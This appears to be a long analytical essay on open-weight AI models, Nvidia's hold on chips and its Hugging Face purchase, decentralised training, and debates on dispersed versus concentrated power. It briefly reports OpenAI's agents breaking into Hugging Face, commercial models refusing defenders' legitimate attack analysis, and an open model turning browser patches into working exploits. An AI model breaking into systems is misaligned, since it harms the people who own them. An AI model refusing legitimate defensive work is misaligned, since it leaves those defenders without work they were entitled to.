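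### CUDA and the alternatives to it

Llama.cpp now supports 17 types of hardware, but contributors have made the most changes for Nvidia's CUDA (about 800), followed by Apple's equivalent, Metal (about 420). Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the CUDA code. The core team wrote much of it, and the most active contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on it in a personal capacity.

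This closely resembles Arthur's model of increasing returns. People improve the software for the chips they already have, which makes those chips more attractive to the next buyer. Unlike the technologies in his basic model, CUDA has an owner, Nvidia, which profits from improvements that other people make for free.

AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads have responded by contributing short files that replace each CUDA instruction with an equivalent of their own. These files let the two companies use most of the code written for Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia still decides how CUDA develops, and its competitors have to keep up.

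Vulkan is a more independent alternative because no chip maker owns it. Before late 2024, Nvidia contributed almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, but by 2026 it was making about half the changes. One change used a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makes of chip could follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia is steering Vulkan towards its own hardware.

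Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that Nvidia has gained influence over Vulkan. Adding faster code for Nvidia's own chips does not remove the code that other chips use, and a count of changes can't show whether Vulkan has become worse for AMD's customers. Speed tests on several makes of chip, before and after Nvidia's changes, would be better evidence.

The market for running models at home is less concentrated than the market for data-centre chips. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia takes 80 to 90 per cent of data-centre chip revenue. CUDA versions made up 24 per cent of downloads of the llama.cpp files labelled for particular hardware, Apple versions 9 per cent and Huawei versions 6 per cent.

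### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Lee and colleagues argued that Hugging Face owed its position to its neutrality. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all of which could use the hub because none of them owned it. Lilly (2026) reported in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 and had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

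On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, so Nvidia can hardly have wanted the company for its current earnings. The price looks more reasonable beside Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips, which reached $107.6 billion in a single quarter. If owning Hugging Face raised those sales by 1 per cent, the extra revenue each quarter would be about seven times Hugging Face's annual revenue.

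Nvidia could increase its sales by keeping the Hugging Face hub open to everyone, so that more people use AI and need chips, or by favouring its own chips there. It has promised to keep the hub open. In his announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that developers would remain free to choose their chips and cloud providers. Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, told reporters that the company had an incentive to stay neutral because the hub's growth depends on trust, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*.

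Nvidia could keep this promise fully and still gain an advantage. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that models on the hub might run fastest on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web (2026) sensibly proposes testing whether models and tools for competing chips remain as easy to publish and find as they were before the sale.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet complete. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI". The report, which NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, adds that such inquiries often end without a lawsuit and that Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia gave up an earlier $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer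 Arm in 2022, after American and European authorities objected.

Huang's resignation in November raised doubts about Nvidia's commitment to open models, and Delangue said Hugging Face would carry on regardless, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Nvidia brought Huang back eleven days later, dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang*. A promise in a chief executive's blog post is much easier to abandon than a regulator's condition on a merger.

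If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the leading chips, their software and the main hub, and will employ the people who maintain a leading file format and the program that reads it. Each layer would still have alternatives, but Nvidia could make many small decisions in its own favour, none of them enough to make most users leave.

### Whether open models take power from the owners of computing resources

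David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that openness leaves power largely where it was. Training a strong model takes more computing power than all but a few firms can afford. Running one for many customers also takes a great deal, and much of it belongs to the same firms. People can use and modify an open model, but they have little say over which models exist in the first place. (Widder also worked on the llama.cpp study, so the two are not independent.)

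The growing size of the best open models supports this argument. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one with 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes. Countries can face hardware constraints too. The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis, who helped negotiate the European Union's latest plan for its chip industry, said Europe had no alternative to American chip designs, as Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia* reports.

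Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue give reasons to expect more from openness in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). If only one company can run a model, that company sets the price, but if the weights are public, any cloud provider can offer it, so providers have to compete. Unhappy customers can then switch providers and keep using the same model.

Open models seem to be much cheaper. Longpre and colleagues cite Nagle and Yue's finding that closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, which leaves open models with 20 per cent and 5 per cent. Closed models therefore earned nearly five times as much for the same amount of use. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gave more recent figures in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* in July 2026. He wrote that open models did about a third of the world's AI work for about 4 per cent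 of the money, which is about a twelvefold difference. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and the two estimates may not count usage in the same way, so they are weak evidence that the gap is growing.

Open models' small share of revenue has less clear implications for power. Customers save money by using these models, which gives them more freedom and makes them harder to exploit. But a developer that earns little from its models needs another source of money to train the next one. Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its other businesses, and Nvidia can give models away because they help to sell chips. If only companies like these can afford to release strong open models, they will decide which ones exist, as Widder, West and Whittaker argued, even if Nagle and Yue are right about prices.

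Firms can also leave suppliers more easily at some layers than at others. A firm that moves an open model from one cloud provider to another escapes the first provider's prices, but both providers may run it on Nvidia's chips. Krikorian thinks control is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an AI agent can remember and do. If that software keeps years of a firm's records in a proprietary format, the firm may be unable to leave even though it could replace the model in an afternoon. He advises developers to store these records in a portable format and to keep a second model ready.

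### What the changes of leadership imply for lock-in

Google, Meta and OpenAI's combined share of open-weight model downloads fell from about half in 2021 to a marginal level by 2025. Throughout this period, developers kept publishing weights on the same hub, and Nvidia remained the leading maker of AI chips. Open-weight development therefore did not keep the same model developers in the lead for even five years. The leading email providers' shares changed much more slowly over a similar period.

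The counting method may exaggerate the speed of change. Longpre and colleagues ignored downloads of models more than a year old, so no single model could lead for long. Turnover among developers is more informative, because a developer could stay ahead by releasing new models. But the count still leaves out people who were content with an old model from Google.

The three American companies also lost less power than their download figures suggest. Google and OpenAI offered their strongest models only as paid services, which Hugging Face's logs do not cover. OpenAI became one of the most influential companies in the world while its share of open downloads collapsed. The figures show that nobody had locked in the lead among open models, but they are weak evidence of who leads in AI as a whole.

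Nvidia has the strongest claim to a lasting position. Its chips stayed dominant as the most popular open models changed from sorting text to drawing pictures and then to solving problems, just as AT&T stayed dominant when transistors replaced valves. But five years is a short time, and Nvidia's competitors are large. Google designs its own AI chips with Broadcom, and AMD has agreed deals worth billions of dollars with AI companies. Three American firms led in open models in 2021, and their lead could reasonably have seemed locked in, but they lost it within about three years.

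## Whether releasing model weights commits later development to a path

Alibaba could stop releasing Qwen models tomorrow, but it could not take back the copies people have already downloaded. Its past releases might also have less direct effects, if developers have built tools and habits around open models or if competition pushes companies to keep releasing new ones. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, copies can remain on thousands of hard drives long after people stop using them.

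### Copies last, but they fall behind

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta's requests to take them down did not stop people sharing them. A developer who releases weights on purpose has even less chance of recalling them. The Apache licence, which many open models use, is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms.

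However, newer models soon overtake the copies. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier, and the gap in scores was 8 points.

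The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies do not always release their strongest models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose scores also differ by about 8 points, came out more than eight months apart.

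Other estimates of the lag mostly fall between three and seven months. Epoch AI had put the average at three months in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used a different index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. The summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven on a furniture-assembly test. The newsletter Interconnects points out that Epoch's index tests models in a simple standard set-up, without the coding software that developers train them to use.

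Even if the lag stays the same, each individual copy falls further behind. Suppose the best closed score rises by *g* points a year and open models are *L* years behind when they come out. After *t* years, a copy trails the best closed model by:

*g* × (*L* + *t*)

In Epoch's data, the best score rose by about 12 points between April 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, with a lag of six months, a new open model starts 6 points behind. A copy of that model is 18 points behind after one year and 30 after two. If progress doubled in speed, the figures would be 12, 36 and 60, even though the lag at release would still be six months. The copy's owner can keep up only by replacing it with a newer model, which requires someone to keep releasing them.

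RedMonk (2026) compares two models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored about 15 per cent in July 2023, while a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93 per cent in May 2026. The Llama model is still as good at arithmetic as it was in 2023, but few people now have a reason to use it.

Whether a released model stays useful after better ones appear depends on the task. A hospital that uses a model to sort its post loses nothing when a better model appears, but a trading firm may lose money if its competitors have one. Harmful abilities can also stay useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can remove that ability from the copies people have already downloaded. Faster updates would make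 it less useful to attackers, but releasing a better closed model would not by itself protect anyone.

People can also improve an old copy with further training or better prompts. Kembery cites an estimate that such methods can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1 per cent of the cost. An old copy then falls behind newer models more slowly, but many of the same methods improve newer models too.

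### Tools, habits and the hardware lottery

In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is the neural network, the type of program behind today's AI models. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to the enormous number of simple calculations involved. Graphics chips, developed for video games, could do many of these calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

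Once an idea succeeds on a chip, chip makers have a reason to design later chips for it, which makes ideas that need different hardware more expensive to try. Hooker explains persuasively why neural networks took so long to succeed. It is harder to know which better ideas were passed over, because nobody has built the chips they would need. The claim that light-water reactors beat a better design is similarly hard to verify.

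The hardware lottery affects both open and closed models. Both kinds run on graphics chips or similar processors, and most models share the same basic design. Meta did not have to change its chips when it stopped releasing the weights of its best model. Hardware may therefore lock in a way of building AI while leaving companies free to decide whether to publish the weights.

Users also seem able to change models without much trouble, as the rapid turnover in downloads suggests. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, describes OpenRouter, a service that sends each request to whichever provider is cheapest or available. He expects a huge number of customers would move to open models if the leading closed companies raised their prices fivefold. Such a move has become more realistic for demanding work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged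 that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

Some ties to a particular model remain. An add-on trained for one model usually won't work with another, so its developer has to retrain it. A model may also perform worse in coding software designed for a competitor's model. These ties probably delay a switch by weeks or months. They also do little to keep anyone using open-weight models, because a firm that can move easily from GPT to Qwen can move back as easily.

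### Companies that changed their minds

Meta did more to popularize open models than any other large American company. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open-source AI was the way forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, so its move away from them was not final either.

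Other developers have moved in both directions:

| Developer | Earlier decision | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Released the Llama models | Kept Muse Spark closed, then released Muse Glimmer |
| OpenAI | Kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed | Released gpt-oss in August 2025, but kept GPT-5 closed |
| Alibaba | Released a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 | Offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services |
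| DeepSeek | Restricted the use of V3 in December 2024 | Released V4 without restrictions in April 2026 |
| Mistral | Limited Mistral Large 2 to research use in July 2024 | Released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence in December 2025 |

Alderson sees a general trend towards stricter terms, with DeepSeek as an exception. The examples of Meta and Alibaba support his view, but Moonshot is a weak example. The licence for its Kimi K2.6 model requires companies whose products have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot had already put the same condition in the licence for its first Kimi K2 model in July 2025, so this requirement had not become stricter.

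Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to lower their prices. But a generic medicine works as well as the original for decades, whereas an old model falls behind. Open models can hold prices down for long only if companies keep releasing new ones.

The supply of open models has so far continued despite Meta's change of policy, because several other companies could take its place. Chinese companies already led in downloads, and they continued to release strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days later, according to the investor Tunguz.

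The greater danger is that all the companies stop releasing model weights for the same reason. Suppose five companies each have a 30 per cent chance of abandoning open releases within a year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all five do so is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If one cause, such as the rising cost of training, determines what they all do, the chance is 30 per cent. Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, so a decision by the Chinese government could be such a cause.

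Charities and universities could keep some open models coming. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes how a non-profit group began training a model in public in September 2026, with its code, experiments and training logs open to everyone. The model will train on 18 trillion tokens and use 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each one. But the computing power is a gift from the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Marin doesn't need a company to profit from the model, but without another donor its next one may have to be much smaller.

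Past releases do not oblige anyone to release another model. They may put pressure on competitors to release theirs, because a company with few customers can attract attention by giving away a good model. That incentive weakens once the company has a leading model it could charge for.

### Training over the internet

Open models would depend less on a few companies if many people could train one together on their own computers. The difficulty is communication between the computers. In ordinary training across several machines, each can hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the data. After every batch, the machines average the changes they have calculated and apply the result to all the copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, one such exchange over a typical home connection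 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind greatly reduced the amount of communication with a method called DiLoCo:

1. All the sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, often 100 or more, without contacting the others.
3. The sites average the total change in each weight.
4. Every site updates its starting weights using that average, then begins another round.

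For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and three sites change it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, the average change is −0.06. In the simplest version, all three sites then continue from 0.94.

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, used this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied the computers, and up to 14 sites on three continents ran at once. The sites communicated every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, so they exchanged 400 times less data than usual. They trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to combine their results.

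A larger run reduced communication further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant send only the 64 biggest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, for a total of 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants kept track of what they had left out and added it to later rounds.

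Covenant-72B let anyone join, whereas INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved contributors. A program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model, which made it harder to cheat. Yet participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and they exchanged their results through storage belonging to one company, Cloudflare. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6 per cent for a Llama 2 model of similar size from July 2023. This is good evidence that the method works, but the result matched a model that was more than two years old.

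0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger decentralised model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. Parameter count does not measure how much training a model received, so it is a poor way to compare the size of training runs.

Home computers can help train a model if each holds only a piece of it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and trained it for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre. In a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery, they had to redesign the training process because standard software is built for a fixed set of similar chips with fast connections, and the whole job stops if one chip drops out.

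No contributor to Avraham and colleagues' model ever held all its weights. The developers see this as an advantage, because contributors could share the income from a model that outsiders cannot copy. Their company, Pluralis, ran the program that admitted new participants and the servers that saved the model's progress, so even a decentralised training run can depend on one company.

A common estimate of the computing power used in training is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. The table combines this estimate with Epoch's figures:

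| Model | Operations | Source of the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6 × 10²² | Mostly consumer graphics cards |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | Thirty approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips |
| Marin (in training) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | A charitable foundation |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | One company |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | One company |

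Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computing power as Grok 4, though Epoch describes its figure for Grok 4 as speculative. Epoch also estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for the largest runs overall. At those rates, the thousandfold gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. But Covenant-72B used only eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is roughly five times a year, no faster than the frontier, although two runs are too few to establish a trend.

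Epoch AI does not expect decentralised training to catch up with centralised training this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. Bitcoin miners, who expect to be paid, own equipment worth about $30 billion, and that sum would buy enough AI chips for a frontier training run. The main difficulty is therefore giving enough people a reason to contribute.

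Large companies can use the same methods to connect data centres they already own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as separate from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a single training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, that together use 10 gigawatts of electricity. Companies will probably build larger individual sites first. If they later spread training across several sites, one company will still control it, even though it no longer depends on one building.

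### Kembery's two paradigms in 2026

Kembery contrasts "Big Compute", in which only companies with huge data centres can build the strongest models, with "Proliferation", in which many more people can build or run capable ones. Under Big Compute, governments can use computing power as a rough guide to which models need attention. As capable models spread, regulators find it harder to know who has them.

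Kembery did not claim that Proliferation would replace Big Compute, but some of his expectations in July 2024 were specific enough to check:

| Expectation in 2024 | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capable models would become smaller and cheaper | Epoch found in 2025 that consumer hardware could match the frontier of a year earlier or less |
| An open model might soon lead the field | Open models still trailed by several months |
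| Meta would keep releasing its frontier models | Meta kept Muse Spark closed |
| OpenAI would continue to release models about a year after deploying them | OpenAI released separate gpt-oss models, but not GPT-4 |
| Decentralised training could become important | It had grown quickly but remained far below the frontier |

Kembery was most accurate about smaller models and least accurate about what particular companies would do. He thought that publishing a frontier model's weights, design and training data would be "financial suicide". DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released the weights of very expensive models, but developers usually keep the training data secret, so these releases have not fully tested his claim.

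Proliferation and Big Compute compete less than Kembery's contrast suggests. In Arthur's model, each person who adopts one technology makes its rival less attractive. But the strongest open models come from large data centres, and developers often improve small models by training them on the output of large ones. Proliferation therefore depends on Big Compute for much of its progress. If companies stopped releasing large models, people could still use and adapt the old ones, but would fall behind.

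### Governments that expect adoption to last

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that open models could become worldwide standards in business and research, so the United States should make sure the leading ones are American. It leaves developers to decide whether to release a model. The plan also warns that countries unable to buy from the United States will turn to its rivals. An executive order issued the same day created a programme to export complete packages of American technology, from chips and data systems to models and applications.

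China's government also supports open models. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Chinese officials present open models as a way for developing countries to share in AI, which would also give Chinese companies more users abroad.

Both policies make more sense if early adoption is hard to reverse. The American packages could make switching hard mainly through their hardware, because a country that has built a data centre around Nvidia's chips can't cheaply replace them. It can replace the model much more easily. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built language models for Southeast Asia on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, then released one based on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. A country can also run a Chinese model on American chips, so neither government necessarily gains control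 of the whole system.

Governments act as if adoption lasts, but this is weak evidence that it does, because they have other reasons to promote their own technology, including export income and prestige. Their support could still help open models survive a loss of commercial interest, at least while the United States and China compete for foreign users. That support might end after one of them wins, because the winner would have less reason to pay for open models once those users could not easily leave.

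## The dispute over what an open or decentralised path would do to power

Open-weight AI could become hard to abandon if governments kept paying for it, or if so many companies depended on open models that no politician dared to restrict them. Some people expect that power would then stay spread out, while others expect a disaster that leads governments to take more control than they have now.

### The technology companies' letter

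In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's debut set off an industry campaign for open weights. The campaign's main document, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is an open letter dated 24 July with 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The longer list on Microsoft's copy of the letter includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

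The signatories argue that when many organisations can build on advanced models, they compete, so a few companies can't keep all the gains. They add that customers who have the weights don't have to depend on a single provider. Their main evidence is the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

Two events that summer provide more direct evidence. In June, the American government placed an export control on two of Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic could not practically enforce a rule about users' nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a model people had already downloaded. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety restrictions got in the way. They ran an open Chinese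 model on their own machines instead, as Idah describes in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*. He concludes only that a model under someone else's control may refuse legitimate work because it can't tell a defender from an attacker.

These events show that open weights can make users more independent, but they don't show that power would stay dispersed. Idah points out that Linux, the open-source operating system, weakened Sun Microsystems and other sellers of proprietary systems. It also helped Google and Amazon grow, and the large cloud companies eventually had far more power over computing infrastructure than Sun ever did. He expects open models to have a similar effect, with power moving from the companies that own models to the companies that own chips and data centres.

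Nvidia would gain from that change. Artzi (2026) suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia also benefits from having many customers too small to design their own chips. Meta gains if models become cheap and its other products do not, and the investment firms that signed the letter own shares in start-ups that would otherwise pay the leading AI companies. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits that academics like him have an interest too, because their research depends on open models.

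The signatories may be right even though they would profit. Their claim about competition is mostly empirical. It would look wrong if open models became widespread but the leading supplier of chips or hosting could still raise prices without losing customers.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks that spreading a technology widely is not enough to keep power dispersed. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that free and decentralised government does best where defending is easier than attacking. Mountains helped protect Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, and helped the peoples of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia, stay out of reach of nearby states. He says the opposite happened on the open steppes of Eurasia.

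Buterin calls his programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters that slow a pandemic and software that is hard to hack.

In a later essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) criticises people who want decentralisation but pay too little attention to defence. If attacking is easy, he argues, there is a constant risk of catastrophe and a risk that someone will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. The letter's signatories assume that open models will help defenders, whereas Buterin thinks people have to build defensive technologies deliberately.

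Buterin's historical evidence is thin. Mountains have protected the Taliban as well as the Swiss, so easy defence may keep outsiders away without making a society free. He acknowledges that a weak central government can leave room for local strongmen.

Defence can also concentrate power. Buterin himself gives the example of email, where the fight against spam favoured large providers. He could reply that this was the wrong kind of defence, because it depended on large operators. But *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Many of Buterin's defensive technologies may turn out to be like solar panels, which almost anyone can use but only a large organisation can manufacture.

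Projects that avoid central control also need funding, but they often have no obvious way to charge for their work, so Buterin proposes new ways of paying for public goods. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks the problem of getting markets to supply enough protection remains unsolved. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax.

Even Buterin would accept a form of central control in an emergency. If legal liability for harm proved too weak, he would support a system that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from each of three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured army or company. But any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing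 to sign.

Buterin forecasts that engineers can make defence cheap without making it depend on a few suppliers. Email counts against this forecast, which would be much less plausible if secure software and vaccines also came to depend on a few suppliers.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Dispersing a technology also gives more people the means to do harm with it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

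His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world is in this condition if it has three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
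2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are involved.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

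He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people have access to such a weapon. Suppose that each year one in a million of them would use it. The chance of an attack in a given year is then about 0.1 per cent if 1,000 people have access, 63 per cent if a million do, and almost 100 per cent if ten million do.

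Bostrom suggests that governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. A company that offers a closed AI model as a service can similarly watch for misuse and refuse requests, which it cannot do after releasing the weights. Bostrom argues that general protection against weapons that are easy to make would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. If he is right, and open models make such weapons available, dispersed power would end in either devastation or much stricter central control.

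Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises a similar concern in *Our position on open-weights models*, his reply to the July letter. He opposes a ban on open models but disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the outcome, though the tests would apply to its models too.

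Defensive technology would reduce the danger, but it would have to be extremely good. If ten million people had the weapon and defences stopped 99 per cent of attacks, an attack would still succeed about every ten years.

Buterin replies that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He mentions a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. Governments would run such a system, and he expects safety rules to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

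The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, adds that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to justify taking away people's freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy period, but he thinks in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. Legislatures sometimes reverse such measures. Congress expanded surveillance powers within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, then ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. Reversing them would be much harder under the surveillance Bostrom describes, because the government could watch everyone who campaigned against it.

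Nielsen thinks many disputes about catastrophic risk depend on whether we live in a vulnerable world or a "friendly" one, where technologies that could cause catastrophe are extremely unlikely. This is a question of fact, but a long period of safety can't settle it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, and might think a large one impossible until they learned enough chemistry to burn everything around them.

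People who agree about the facts might still disagree about how much surveillance to accept to avoid a given risk. Amodei's narrower claim is easier to test. If highly capable open models circulated for years, and defenders regularly dealt with new threats before attackers could use them, his concern would look exaggerated.

### Whether scale decides anyway

Barak wants a decentralised future but worries that concentrated power could be the "default path". In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM. A group of Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap ones that people could use for themselves, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI has developed in the opposite direction, towards ever larger data centres, and the few organisations that can afford them might capture most of the economic value.

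He does not think this settles the matter. Legislators and institutions can give up some efficiency to preserve people's independence, and he wants them to build the distribution of power into the technology from the start. He says little about how they would do this if less efficient countries and companies lose to their competitors.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more specific proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, so researchers who want to work on one usually have to join one of a few private companies. Konwinski wants universities and other institutions to share very large computing resources through a research commons, with public and charitable funding. He points out that the internet stayed open because particular people made its protocols open, although telecommunications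 companies at the time had good reasons to prefer a closed system.

The internet shows how much early decisions can matter, but email's open protocol did not stop a few companies from dominating email. Another difficulty, according to Artzi, is that open-source software relies mainly on labour, which people can choose to give away, whereas training a model also requires a great deal of hardware and energy.

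Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and he hopes that having less money would lead researchers to methods the companies have overlooked. That has happened before in science, but it is a poor basis for a plan, because a rich company can adopt a published method and run it on more chips.

Barak and Konwinski differ from the July letter's signatories mainly over how much an advantage in computing power will matter. If small groups repeatedly matched the leading models with a fraction of the computing power, that would be strong evidence against the fear that scale decides who has power. If a well-funded commons kept falling further behind, Konwinski's plan would have failed to disperse power, even if it produced excellent research.

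### Rules for keeping power dispersed

Some critics of the large AI companies want communities to own and govern small AI models together. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that they could not do this by voluntary agreement. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set common technical standards and settle disputes between communities. The communities would also need subsidies or legal protection to survive competition from large companies. It is often unclear who belongs to a community, and the people who attend its meetings may be activists and professionals who don't represent the rest.

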